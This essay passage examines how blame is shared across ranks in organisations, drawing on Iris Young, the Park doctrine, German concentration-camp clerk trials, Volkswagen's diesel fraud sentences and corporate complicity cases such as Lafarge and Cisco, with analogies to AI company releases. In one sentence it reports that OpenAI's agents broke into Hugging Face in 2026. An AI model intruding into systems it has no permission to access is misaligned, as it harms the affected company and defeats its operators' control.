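The chief executive has the most to do and the intern the least on three of the four considerations, but Young did not say how to weight them. They are best understood as prompts for someone deciding where to put their effort. A critic who wants to grade blame can use power and perhaps privilege, but not interest.

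### Can such a duty stay free of blame?

Young was still working on a book on the subject, *Responsibility for Justice*, when she died in 2006. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewed the book, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote its foreword. Nussbaum objected that Young could not treat responsibility as only about the future. If someone has a duty to act this year and does nothing, next year we can blame them for neglecting it.

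Young held that we may criticise people who fail to act but shouldn't blame them, because blame makes people defensive and sets them arguing over whose fault it is. That may be good advice for a campaigner, but it doesn't answer Nussbaum, since a person can deserve blame even when expressing it would be unhelpful.

Nussbaum's objection is most convincing when applied to people with a definite task. If the chief executive has signed the agency contract five years in a row without asking about wages, we can name the days on which she should have asked. It is harder to say when the intern failed. A duty to join others in collective action has no deadline and can be met in many ways, so missing one meeting doesn't breach it. Blaming the intern would make little sense unless she had ignored the matter for a long time despite easy chances to help.

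The political theorist Maeve McKeown goes further than Nussbaum in arguing that powerful agents deserve blame from the start. Unlike a shopper who takes part in an unjust system without meaning to, a global clothing brand has the means to improve conditions at its suppliers and profits from not doing so. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* makes the related complaint that Young's model leads us to play down the American people's culpability for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the Iraq war.

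McKeown is right about brands that have known of the abuses for decades, but her point is easier to apply to a company than to the individuals in it. A new chief executive has great power and hasn't yet failed to use it. How much blame she deserves depends on what she does once she has had time to read the contracts, so Nussbaum's version seems better for individuals.

### When power to prevent is not enough

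A rich competitor could have prevented the contamination in Baltimore by buying Acme and cleaning its warehouses, but nobody would blame him for not doing so. Blaming someone for a harm they could have prevented also requires the premise that they had a duty to prevent it.

In Park's case the statute supplied that premise. The Supreme Court said that he was guilty because he had failed in a duty that his authority and the statute together imposed on him. It defended the duty as no stricter than the public may expect of people who "voluntarily assume positions of authority" in businesses that affect health. The point about voluntary acceptance holds even without a statute, because a person who accepts a post, with its salary and powers, accepts the tasks that go with it.

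In an AI company, this gives people different duties over the same release. The chief executive has to make sure that somebody competent has tested the model and that she will hear about bad results. A senior researcher in charge of part of the testing must do it honestly and report what she finds, and if her report disappears she should ask what happened to it. The intern probably only has to do the assigned work carefully and tell a supervisor about anything alarming. If the model then does harm that a delay would have prevented, each is to blame only for any failure in their own duty.

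Some power also comes with a duty not to use it. A researcher with the right password might be able to delete the model the night before its release. That would prevent the harm, but she has no authority to do it, and the company could not function if every employee with a password acted on their own fears. There may be emergencies in which she should do it anyway, but in an ordinary dispute about risk, it would be unfair to count the password as part of her power and blame her for not using it.

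A person with a clear duty to prevent a harm may have done enough even if the harm occurs. Suppose a president inspects every warehouse, replaces the doors and hires a good pest controller, and a mouse still gets in. One more trap in the right corner would have stopped it. Under the Park doctrine he might be guilty, because the Court demanded the highest standard of foresight and excused only what was "objectively impossible", but morally he is no more to blame than the forklift driver whose brakes failed.

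### Who could stop the training in 2026

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic reported the same month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause. These companies could evidently stop work of this kind, at least for a while.

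A company's announcement does not settle which people had that power, but the behaviour of staff is some evidence. The Irish Times reported in September that after an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over the dangers of AI, workers at several companies urged their top executives to pause development. They probably would not have asked if they could have paused it themselves. Brookings' venture capitalist, who believes that researchers hold more power than their chief executives, concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that the leaders control the budgets. An engineer may be able to halt a training run from her keyboard, but management can restart it.

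This makes it hard for a chief executive to claim she had no power over her company's training. Executives usually cite competition instead. The Irish Times lists several pressures on the companies. Chinese start-ups have produced competitive models and might overtake anyone who slows down. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to go public within a year. Some people at the companies fear that agreeing to slow down together would break antitrust law.

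The antitrust worry applies to agreements between rivals, so it doesn't prevent one company from pausing alone. The other two make a pause expensive. That can affect blame, because a duty to take precautions rarely means taking them at any price, but it doesn't make a company powerless to pause. The pauses of 2026 took place while the Chinese start-ups were competing and the share sales were being planned. But they lasted weeks, and a company that survives a two-week pause might not survive a two-year one.

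The plea is strongest when the harm would happen anyway. If the danger comes from the whole industry moving too fast, a chief executive who stops may only hand the lead to someone more reckless. She could be right about that and still have full power over how her own model affects its users. As the Supreme Court remarked about the shops and the warehouses, being unable to control everything does not excuse someone from responsibility for the part they can control.

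She also has some power over the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slower pace, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed. It is easy to agree with an essay, and their agreement may lead to nothing. But executives who can get each other's public support within days have the collective ability that Young had in mind, which an intern lacks.

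Moral critics could fairly borrow the Park rule that a manager who claims to have been powerless must produce evidence of it. A chief executive who says that competition left her no choice should be able to show what shorter pause she considered, which rivals or officials she approached, and what they answered.

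## Junior staff convicted: concentration camp clerks and Volkswagen engineers

Under the Park doctrine, executives are guilty because they had power and failed to use it. German courts have convicted a bookkeeper and a typist of helping with murder in concentration camps, although people in such jobs have hardly any power over what an organisation does. In 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four Volkswagen managers of fraud over diesel cars rigged to pass emissions tests, and gave the most senior of them the lightest sentence. These crimes are far too different to compare in gravity, but in both sets of cases the judges had to decide how much an employee's rank mattered.

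### The old demand for a link to particular killings

In 1969 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest criminal court, refused to treat everyone who had "somehow" worked in the Auschwitz extermination programme as responsible for everything that happened there. After that, prosecutors in practice had to link a suspect to particular killings. According to Jungle World, a German weekly, service alone in an extermination camp was not enough for a conviction until the 2011 trial of John Demjanjuk, a former camp guard.

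The older approach protected the decent principle that people answer for what they did, not for where they worked. But the camps divided the work so finely that most employees never killed anybody themselves. A man who guarded suitcases could always point out that no prosecutor had shown which deaths he had helped to cause. Jungle World criticises the courts for ignoring this division of labour, and attributes the change partly to terrorism and organised crime, which made German judges pay more attention to how criminal groups share out tasks. In the BGH's *Beihilfe zum Mord* (2024), a judgment on a camp typist, the judges called the prosecution practice after 1969 misguided and accepted that their court's old ruling had helped to cause it.

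### Oskar Gröning, the bookkeeper

Gröning volunteered for the SS in 1940 as a convinced Nazi. He did not want to fight at the front, so he worked as a paymaster, and in September 1942 the SS transferred him to Auschwitz. His main job was to sort the deportees' money by currency, record it and take it to Berlin. In July 2015 a court in Lüneburg sentenced him to four years in prison for aiding 300,000 murders. That number was the court's minimum estimate of how many people the SS gassed on arrival between May and July 1944, when 141 trains brought about 430,000 Jews from Hungary.

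On at least three days in that period, Gröning also stood on the arrival ramp with a pistol, guarding luggage. SS men at Auschwitz stole constantly, and their superiors mostly let them, but on the ramp the deportees were watching, and the SS had just told them that their luggage would follow. By guarding the suitcases against theft, Gröning helped keep the victims unsuspecting on their way to the gas chambers. This linked his work fairly directly to the deaths of the people on those trains.

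*Beihilfe zum Massenmord im Konzentrationslager „Auschwitz“* (BGH, 2016) upheld Gröning's conviction even for aiding the murder of people whose trains arrived while he was at his desk. The judges reasoned that the Nazi leaders could order the murder of the Hungarian Jews, and expect it to happen quickly, only because they already had a camp with obedient staff. Gröning belonged to that staff and knew what the camp was for, so he had helped the people who gave the order, although they did not know him.

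This argument could extend guilt too far. The leaders also relied on somebody to cook for the guards, and the cook may have known as much as Gröning. The BGH's ruling was narrower than its reasoning and leaves the cook's case open, which is probably wise. It held that general service at Auschwitz can count as help at least where a court has found that the defendant had specific tasks closely connected with the killing, such as ramp duty and handling the victims' money, within a defined operation. It also repeated that belonging to a criminal group does not by itself make a member guilty of the group's crimes.

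Under German law, a person aids a crime by furthering it or making it easier, even if the help did not change the outcome. Gröning therefore could not defend himself by saying that another clerk could have sorted the money. He was probably as powerless to stop the trains as Drosihn, the technician whom the Hamburg court acquitted, was to stop the gas, but unlike Drosihn he clearly contributed to the crime.

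### Irmgard Furchner, the commandant's typist

Furchner was 18 when she started work at the Stutthof camp near Danzig in June 1943, after two years as a typist in a bank. Until April 1945 she was the only shorthand typist in the commandant's office, where she took dictation and typed his letters and orders. In December 2022 a court in Itzehoe convicted her of aiding 10,505 murders and five attempted murders. About 9,500 of the victims had died of the conditions in the camp, and the SS had gassed most of the others there. The court gave her a suspended two-year juvenile sentence. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) dismissed her appeal in August 2024, when she was 99 (*Conviction of a Former Civilian Employee at Stutthof Concentration Camp final*, 2024).

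The letters bore no typist's initials, so nobody could show which ones she had typed. She was the only typist, worked long hours and had no long absences, so the trial judges inferred that most of the official correspondence had passed through her hands. That correspondence included orders for materials used in the gassings and detailed letters about transports to Auschwitz. The BGH accepted the inference and found only a theoretical possibility that she had typed none of the incriminating letters.

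The inference is safer than the one the Hamburg prosecutors drew about Weinbacher, Tesch's deputy, because a typist can hardly avoid learning what is in a letter she takes down and types. Furchner could also see part of the path to the gas chamber from the office windows, and the judges thought she must have noticed the prisoners' condition and the smell of burning bodies.

However, the judges did not hold Furchner responsible for two groups of killings in the summer of 1944, according to a copy of the trial judgment published by Diario Constitucional (2024), a Chilean legal news site. SS men, some of them in doctors' coats, had shot about 300 prisoners in the neck while pretending to measure their height. The SS had also gassed a group of wounded Soviet prisoners of war. The judges were not convinced that Furchner knew about the shootings at all, and thought she had probably heard about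 the gassing only afterwards, which would not make her a helper in it.

The judges found that she could have resigned at any time without danger, and that a spell of unemployment would not have excused her for staying. Other women in comparable jobs had asked for a transfer soon after starting and suffered no harm for it.

### Was typing neutral everyday work?

On appeal, the judges had to consider whether Furchner's typing was ordinary office work of a kind that German law sometimes exempts from criminal liability. A baker who sells bread to a burglar helps him in a small way, but would have sold it to anyone. Without some limit, a great deal of normal business could become criminal because the seller knew too much about the customer.

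Whether the BGH applies the exemption depends on what the offender is doing and what the helper knows. If the offender's activity is exclusively criminal and the helper knows this, the help always loses its everyday character, and the judges call it "solidarity" with the offender. If the offender's activity is partly lawful and the help is confined to the lawful part, it is not a crime. The test is whether the help would still make sense without the offence. A helper who merely thinks a criminal use possible may usually trust that it will not happen. She loses that protection if she recognised a risk so high that she was in effect choosing to support somebody plainly inclined to crime.

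Furchner's lawyers argued that in 1943 the camp still held prisoners for their labour and was not yet a place of extermination. The judges replied that the hunger, cold and forced labour were themselves killing people, and that she had known about these conditions from the start. They considered running the camp an exclusively criminal activity. Even if a few of her letters ordered harmless goods, they held, her work as a whole could not be separated from the murders. They did not decide whether any job in a concentration camp could be neutral. Legal scholars disagree on this.

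Verfassungsblog's *Die Grenzen der „Neutralität“* (2024) welcomes the judgment for making this exemption more precise. But the part that Furchner's case did not need is the most useful to ordinary employers, because most companies that do something wrong also do much that is lawful. A payroll clerk at Volkswagen paid the people who wrote the cheating software, but a company has to pay salaries whether or not there is a fraud. An engineer who wrote code to recognise an emissions test, knowing what it was for, worked on the fraud itself.

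The same distinction would apply if an AI company concealed a failed safety test. A recruiter does not help with the concealment by hiring staff, even if she has heard rumours about it. A junior engineer does help if she deletes the failed result knowing why her manager wants it gone. An administrator who runs the computers for every team, including the one hiding the result, would probably not be liable under the German test, since the company needs working computers anyway. Morally, though, if she knows what the team is doing, she should at least raise it with somebody.

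### How low rank affected the sentence

German law punishes murder with life imprisonment. Hefendehl's *Teilnahme (Teil 2)* describes a compulsory reduction for those who only helped, which for an adult replaces life with three to 15 years. Gröning's four years were therefore near the bottom of the range.

The judges could not establish how mature Furchner had been at 18 and 19, so they gave her the benefit of the doubt and applied juvenile law, with a maximum sentence of ten years. The compulsory reduction therefore did not apply directly, but the judges still held that helping with the murders involved clearly less guilt than committing them. They also counted in her favour that she was at the bottom of the chain of command, that she had grown up under Nazi indoctrination, and that she had accepted the killings with indifference but had not sought them. They counted against her the enormous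 number of victims and the 22 months she had stayed. Two years is the longest juvenile sentence that a German court can suspend.

Furchner's low rank thus reduced her punishment but did not remove her guilt. It also understated her importance. The judges placed her at the lower end of the hierarchy, but in the same passage they described her desk as the camp's most important junction and her as part of the leadership's inner circle. They treated the leaders' trust mainly as a reason for leniency, because it made leaving harder for a teenager who wanted to please them. That trust could also have counted against her, since a typist they did not need to watch was more useful to leaders who were committing murder.

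The compulsory reduction depends on a person's role in the crime, and a court can misjudge that role. In 1957 a court in Bochum convicted the Stutthof commandant only as an accessory to the murder of several hundred people. In 2024 the BGH saw no obstacle to treating him as a principal, which is surely right. If a court can classify the man who ran the camp as an accessory, that category does not reliably protect juniors more than their superiors.

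Comparing sentences across these trials doesn't help much either. In 2016 a court in Detmold gave a man five years for aiding 170,000 murders, according to the decision reprinted by HRRS, an online law journal. He died before the BGH could rule on his appeal. Gröning had received a year less for aiding 300,000. At that scale sentences can't be proportional to the number of victims, and the judges did not try to make them so.

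### The Volkswagen sentences

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when a car was on a test bench and cut its nitrogen oxide emissions. On the road, the emissions were much higher. The fraud became public in the United States in September 2015 and involved several million cars worldwide.

dpa-AFX's *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025), a German news agency report, gives the posts and sentences of the four managers whom the Braunschweig court convicted in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) names two of them, Jens Hadler and Hanno Jelden, and AFP's *Four Ex-VW Managers Found Guilty Over 'Dieselgate'* (2025) names a third, Heinz-Jakob Neusser. A Munich court had already convicted Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, as dpa-AFX's *VW-Abgasaffäre ohne Ende* reports.

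| Person | Post | Role or position in the case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Winterkorn | Chief executive of the Volkswagen group | Denies all criminal responsibility | No verdict; case provisionally discontinued because he is unfit for trial |
| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive of Audi | Convicted in the first German criminal verdict of the affair | 1 year 9 months, suspended, and a payment of €1.1 million; final |
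| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Board member for development, Volkswagen brand | Highest-ranking of the four in Braunschweig | 1 year 3 months, suspended; under appeal |
| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel-engine development, 2007–2011 | "At the centre of events", in the court's view; more than 2 million cars | 4½ years in prison; under appeal |
| Hanno Jelden | Head of drive electronics | Aggravated fraud involving nearly 3 million cars | 2 years 7 months in prison; under appeal |
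| A former head of department | Middle management | First Volkswagen employee to admit the fraud to US authorities | 1 year 10 months, suspended; under appeal |

The rule from the camp cases holds only in part here. Working under a board did not excuse Hadler or Jelden, and it did not get them lighter sentences than their superiors. Hadler's sentence was more than three times as long as Neusser's. The Farben sentences did not follow rank either.

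None of these people was as junior as Furchner, since even the department head managed others. In a later Braunschweig trial, prosecutors have charged lower-ranking people. The five defendants, who include employees of a supplier, are accused of helping to develop the software or otherwise supporting its development, and the charges include aiding fraud. If the court convicts them as helpers, it will have to reduce their penalties.

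### What explains the sentences besides rank

What each man did, and from what date, probably explains much of the difference in their sentences. The Braunschweig judges found all four guilty of fraud as members of a gang, but each only from the time he knew about the software. They put the damage at about €2.1 billion and held that the four were not equally responsible for it. A board member who learns of a fraud years after it began is answerable for fewer cars than an engineer who was there near the beginning. The number of cars can't fully explain the sentences, though, because Jelden's conviction covered more cars than Hadler's, yet Jelden's sentence was almost two years shorter. The judges evidently gave more weight to Hadler's central role in the scheme.

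The department head was the first to confess to the Americans, and this cooperation may explain why he avoided prison, but cooperation is unlikely to explain Neusser's even lighter sentence. Admissions of guilt also explain little about the sentences in this trial, because the defence lawyers asked for three acquittals and one formal warning. In Furchner's case, the judges gave some credit for her answers to investigators over the years and her conduct during the 15-month trial.

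Moral critics should be careful about treating such discounts as evidence of lesser blame. A confession can show that a person has understood what he did, and it may help others to stop the harm. But courts and prosecutors also reward it because it saves them work and gives them evidence against others, and neither reason makes his part in the fraud any smaller. An engineer with no evidence to offer may serve longer than a colleague who did more but can give prosecutors useful details.

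Who gets punished also depends on the evidence. The presiding judge in Braunschweig, Christian Schütz, complained that some witnesses had deliberately given false or vague testimony, partly because they had been involved themselves, and said one had lied shamelessly. Prosecutors had dropped some cases in return for payments, which raised the suspicion that witnesses were giving convenient testimony to protect themselves. Schütz thought his own chamber would not have dropped all of those cases. He also said many people had developed the engines within a very hierarchical system, and that prosecutors had not charged everyone who played a key role.

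A company's records tend to make the engineer's part easier to prove than the executive's. The engineer leaves dated designs, code and test results, while the executive may have heard about the problem in a meeting without proper minutes. AI companies will probably have the same imbalance, because software teams routinely record who changed which line of code. If an AI company conceals a dangerous fault, outsiders may learn exactly what a junior engineer did but only roughly what the chief executive knew. This would not mean that the engineer was more to blame.

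Prosecutors are now also pursuing managers who did not build anything. dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* describes a fifth trial in Braunschweig, where six former managers face charges that include knowing about the software and failing to stop the production and marketing of the cars. American courts convicted Park for a similar failure, but these prosecutors allege knowledge. Two of the defence lawyers have rejected the charges, and the court has planned hearings until December 2028.

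### Why employees went to prison before the top was tried

The Braunschweig court had meant to try Winterkorn alongside the four managers, but it separated his case because of his health before the trial opened in September 2021. He later appeared in court for a few days, but an accident interrupted his trial. AWP's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten* describes him as one of the key figures in the affair and notes that he is presumed innocent. Courts in the United States and Germany have sentenced other former employees to prison, and some have already served their terms.

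The delay in Winterkorn's case therefore does not show that the courts considered him less culpable than the engineers. No court has decided what he knew, so we cannot treat him as guilty just because he was in charge. He was 78 by the time of the Braunschweig verdict, almost ten years after the fraud came to light. Long investigations generally favour the people at the top because they tend to be older than their staff.

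The same effect was far stronger in the camp cases. Furchner was still alive to stand trial largely because she had been so young when she worked at Stutthof. An officer who was 40 in 1943 would have been 118 when her trial opened. If German courts had stopped in the 1960s requiring a link to particular killings, prosecutors could have charged many more of the people who gave the orders, and a typist might have been a low priority.

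The four Volkswagen managers see themselves as scapegoats. They are right if they mean that others who were deeply involved have escaped trial, as the judge more or less confirmed. That may be a good reason to criticise the prosecutors, and perhaps to think the managers unlucky. But Hadler would deserve no less blame for his own part in the fraud if every other key figure were tried too.

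## What makes a helper an accomplice: Charles Taylor, Twitter and Lafarge

Oskar Gröning and Irmgard Furchner, the camp clerks, worked inside the organisation that did the killing. Many helpers are outsiders, such as companies that sell weapons or software to a government, and their products usually have lawful uses too. Courts therefore need a contribution threshold, the least amount or kind of help that makes someone an accomplice. A threshold set too low would make a postman guilty of crimes committed through the letters he delivers, while one set too high would let a supplier go on selling goods despite knowing exactly what the customer does with them.

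### Weapons for Sierra Leone and Bosnia

Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia from 1997 to 2003, sent arms, ammunition and men to rebels who murdered, raped and mutilated civilians in neighbouring Sierra Leone. In 2012 the Special Court for Sierra Leone found that he had substantial influence over the rebel leaders but not effective control, so it did not hold him responsible as their superior. It did convict him of aiding and abetting their crimes and of planning some of them, and sentenced him to 50 years in prison. The appeal judges upheld the sentence in September 2013.

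The judges in Charles Taylor's case required that an aider and abettor's help have a substantial effect on the crimes. The helper also had to know that he was assisting the crimes, or be aware of a substantial likelihood that he was. An effect can be substantial even if the crimes would have happened anyway, so Taylor could not escape liability by showing that the rebels had other sources of ammunition.

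Seven months earlier, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had acquitted Momčilo Perišić on rather similar facts. As chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, he had supplied weapons, ammunition and officers to the Bosnian Serb army, which shelled civilians in Sarajevo and murdered thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica. The trial judges sentenced him to 27 years in prison. The appeal judges held that when a helper is far from the crimes, the prosecution must also prove "specific direction", meaning that the help was aimed at the crimes and not just at the war, and they found no such proof against Perišić.

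The judges in Taylor's appeal refused to adopt the specific direction requirement, and in January 2014 another panel of ICTY appeal judges rejected it in the case of Nikola Šainović, a former Yugoslav deputy prime minister, and other officials. Perišić stayed free because the tribunal declined to reopen his acquittal.

The motive for the rule was reasonable. Governments often arm allies whose soldiers commit some crimes, and few people think every defence minister who does so is an accomplice to murder. But specific direction also protects a minister who sends rifles for the whole war effort knowing that soldiers will use a third of them on civilians. Asking what the recipient mainly does is a better way to protect those who arm ordinary allies. The Special Court found that attacking civilians was part of how Taylor's rebels fought, so it was hard to help their war without helping their crimes.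 German judges reasoned similarly about Furchner's typing when they called running the Stutthof camp an exclusively criminal activity.

### Knowledge or purpose

The prosecution did not have to prove that Taylor wanted anyone mutilated. The Rome Statute seems to require more, because under Article 25(3)(c) a person who assists a crime must do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Under that rule, Bruno Tesch, who sold Zyklon B to the SS, could have argued that his purpose was to sell gas rather than to help kill people.

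Article 25(3)(d) closes part of this gap. It covers any other contribution to a crime committed by a group acting with a common purpose. The contribution must be intentional, but the helper doesn't have to share the group's aim if he knows the group intends to commit the crime. A supplier who would not be guilty under the purpose test may therefore still be guilty under this article if his customers are a group with a criminal plan.

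Two of Coco's hypothetical cases show the difference. In one, a software engineer at a state intelligence agency writes a social media algorithm that promotes inflammatory posts about an ethnic minority, knowing that this will escalate persecution. He easily meets the knowledge test, but he meets the purpose test only if he wants the persecution and isn't just trying to please his boss. In the other, an intelligence officer oversees a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, and the government later uses its results to detain them arbitrarily. She recognised the potential for misuse but thought national security justified the system. She might not meet even the knowledge test, because recognising that a tool could be misused is different from knowing that it will be.

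Someone who wants the harm is more to blame than someone who merely accepts it, as the mental-state ladder suggests, but that is a weak reason to excuse the second person. When a regime uses a supplier's equipment to torture people, they are harmed just as much if the supplier only wanted to be paid.

American courts apply a purpose test, which requires a criminal accomplice to take part in the offence as something he wishes to bring about. The test makes more sense where the law can punish helpers as severely as principals, as American federal law can. Moral critics don't have to choose between full guilt and none, so they can instead follow German law in treating helping as a lesser guilt.

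### Twitter and the burglar's bookkeeper

On 1 January 2017 a gunman acting for Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an American law that lets victims claim damages from anyone who aids a terrorist attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS recruited and raised money on their platforms, that the companies' algorithms had recommended ISIS posts to the users most likely to be interested, and that the companies had removed too few of those posts. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh et al* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, even if true, did not amount to aiding the attack.

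Congress had told the courts to follow a 1983 decision about a burglar, Bernard Welch, and his partner, Linda Hamilton. Welch went out most evenings, came home with jewellery and antiques, and melted down some of the metal in his garage. Hamilton did the bookkeeping. She recorded payments from his customers but none to any supplier, and she falsified her tax returns at his direction. During one burglary Welch killed the householder, Michael Halberstam. Hamilton was not there and apparently knew nothing about it, but the court held her liable for the death because she had knowingly helped with the thefts and killing is a foreseeable risk of burglary.

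That court listed six factors for deciding whether help is substantial: the nature of the wrong, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, their relationship with the wrongdoer, their state of mind, and how long the help lasted. Most of these counted against Hamilton, although she was absent from the killing. She had lived with Welch for five years, and her work made the wealth from stolen goods look legitimate.

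The social media companies' relationship with ISIS was very different. The U.S. Supreme Court treated their platforms and algorithms as general infrastructure, available to billions of people on the same terms. The family did not claim that the companies had given ISIS special treatment or that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. They mostly complained that the companies had failed to act, but they identified no legal duty to expel users like ISIS. The judges thought that even if such a duty had existed, breaking it would not have turned distant inaction into knowing and substantial help. Otherwise a telephone company could be liable for almost any crime it knew its customers were discussing.

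The judges also said that the less substantial the help, the stronger the evidence must be that the helper knowingly took part in the wrong. A court can infer knowing participation more readily if the help is direct and extraordinary. Courthouse News quotes a related passage, which says that help must be more intentional when its link to the wrong is weaker. Mentzer (2025) proposes that lower courts apply this trade-off as an explicit sliding scale in terrorism cases.

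A locksmith who teaches a public evening class would have to know a good deal about a pupil's plans before anyone could call him an accomplice to that pupil's burglary. If he opens a stranger's front door for the pupil at night, we need much less evidence about what he expected the pupil to do.

The sliding scale is useful for moral judgement too, but the decision's treatment of screening is less so, because a moral critic should not reward a company for avoiding reviews of what its customers do. The judges saw no reason to think the companies had carefully screened content before users uploaded it. By this reasoning, a company that does look learns more and moves closer to liability. In a separate claim, the family alleged that Google had reviewed and approved ISIS videos on YouTube and then shared advertising revenue with ISIS. The claim failed because the family had not said how much money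 was involved, how many accounts Google had approved or what the videos contained. With those details it might have been the strongest part of the case, and it existed only because Google had allegedly reviewed the videos.

### Gun makers and a surveillance system

In 2025 the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to guns. Mexico had sued seven American manufacturers, alleging that they aided illegal sales that supplied its drug cartels. Justice Elena Kagan's unanimous opinion in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), held that a manufacturer doesn't become an accomplice merely by failing to make independent retailers obey the law. A federal statute protecting the gun industry therefore barred the suit. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that the industry did not win complete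 protection. A manufacturer that picked out a particular criminal dealer and helped it to sell would have a much weaker defence.

A 2026 U.S. Supreme Court case could have tested whether supplying a tailored product is enough to make a company an accomplice. Members of the religious movement Falun Gong sued the technology company Cisco over Golden Shield, a surveillance system that they said the Chinese authorities had used to find and torture them. The dissent in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) summarises their complaint, which alleges that Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build such a system, that Cisco promised to tailor it to the campaign against Falun Gong, and that Cisco engineers in California designed it and kept improving it. Cisco called the allegations unfounded and offensive.

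If the allegations are true, almost every factor that helped Twitter counts against Cisco. The plaintiffs say Cisco built a special product for one customer, knowing what that customer planned to do to the victims. An appeal court had found in 2023 that they had plausibly alleged that Cisco provided essential technical help while aware that abuses such as torture were substantially likely.

The Supreme Court ended the suit in June 2026 without deciding whether Cisco had been an accomplice. It held, by six votes to three, that American courts may not use the Alien Tort Statute, the 1789 law the plaintiffs relied on, to create new rights to sue over breaches of international norms. It also held, by eight votes to one, that a separate law on torture does not cover those who aid torturers, which ended a claim against two Cisco executives, according to AsiaOne's *US Supreme Court ends suit alleging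 Cisco helped China pursue Falun Gong*.

David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, criticised the ruling in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026). The ruling makes such suits far harder to bring in the United States, but it doesn't change who is to blame. The majority's reasons concerned foreign policy and the powers of Congress, and an engineer can't use either to justify having built the system.

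### Lafarge: paying to keep a plant open

On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted the cement company Lafarge and eight people of financing terrorism in Syria. Boursorama's *Lafarge reconnu coupable de financement du terrorisme en Syrie* (2026) reports the court's finding that the company paid nearly €5.6 million to three jihadist groups, chiefly ISIS, in 2013 and 2014. Lafarge spent some of the money on fuel and other materials for making cement, and the rest on getting staff and goods through checkpoints so that its plant at Jalabiya could stay open during the civil war.

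Financing terrorism is a separate offence in French law. A person commits it by providing money knowing that someone means to use at least part of it for terrorism, whether or not an attack follows. The prosecution therefore did not have to trace Lafarge's money to a particular bomb, whereas the Alassaf family in effect had to connect Twitter to the attack on one nightclub. The Paris judges still found that the payments had enabled the groups to prepare attacks, including those in France in January 2015.

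The Lafarge defendants said they were victims of extortion. The presiding judge, Isabelle Prévost-Desprez, doubted this because several internal messages referred to "negotiations" or "agreements", and she described the relationship with ISIS as a genuine commercial partnership. Christian Herrault, the former deputy managing director, argued that leaving would have abandoned the plant's workers, so the managers had chosen the less bad of two bad options.

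Lafarge's unequal treatment of its staff makes that argument less persuasive. It evacuated the foreigners in 2012 but left the Syrians to run the plant, according to Premium Times' *Lafarge, it's former executives convicted of financing terrorism*. In September 2014 Lafarge hurriedly evacuated the plant, and ISIS captured it the next day. Some of the Syrians later joined Sherpa, a French anti-corruption group, in filing a criminal complaint against the company.

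Bruno Lafont, the chief executive, was sentenced to six years and Herrault to five, and both went to prison immediately. CemNet's *French court convicts Lafarge executives over Syria plant payments* reports that Firas Tlass, a Syrian intermediary, was sentenced in his absence to seven years. The shortest sentence was 18 months. The court also fined the company €1.125 million, the maximum for the offence, and imposed a joint customs fine of €4.57 million on the company and four executives for breaking sanctions. Lafont's lawyer said he would appeal.

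The longest of these sentences went to Tlass, who was outside the company's hierarchy. Lafarge paid the groups through him, though his absence from the trial may also have counted against him. Within the company, the chief executive received a longer sentence than his deputy, whereas at Volkswagen the highest-ranking of the four managers received the lightest sentence.

The prosecution's case against Lafont suggests that the executives differed from the managers in Syria in their power to close the plant. Swissinfo's *Empresa francesa de cimento Lafarge é condenada por 'financiar o terrorismo'* reports that prosecutors believed Lafont was fully informed and gave "clear instructions" to keep the plant running, a choice they considered purely economic. A local manager could negotiate the price of getting a lorry through a checkpoint, but could not decide to abandon a plant that had cost about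 $680 million. If the prosecutors were right, Lafont had the power to stop the payments, as well as the knowledge that the Farben judges found unproven for most of the directors.

This does not clear the local managers. Someone who handed over the money knew at least as well as the executives where it was going, and the payments could not continue without people like him. But he faced armed groups on the roads, while the executives faced the loss of an investment. That difference is a reason to blame the executives more, even if both gave substantial help with full knowledge.

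### The Lundin trial in Sweden

Another corporate complicity case is still undecided. Ian Lundin, the former chief executive of the Swedish company Lundin Oil, and Alex Schneiter, its former vice-president, are accused of complicity in war crimes in southern Sudan between 1999 and 2003. Hearings in their trial, the longest ever held in Sweden, ran from September 2023 to May 2026. The Stockholm district court postponed its judgment from 3 December 2026 to 17 February 2027 because the judges needed more time to write it (Stockholms tingsrätt, *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, 2026).

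The prosecution alleges that the two men asked Sudan's government to make its army responsible for security at Block 5A, an exploration field. Prosecutors say the army and an allied militia then bombed the area from the air, shot civilians from helicopters and burned crops to take control of it, according to Africanews' *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs accused* (2026). Dagens PS's *Nota i miljardklass när Lundin-rättegång avslutas* reports that the indictment also alleges the men knew soldiers and militiamen were killing people and driving others out to make way for the company's exploration. Both men deny the charges, saying that the company had no such relationship with the government and that the indictment contains many factual errors.

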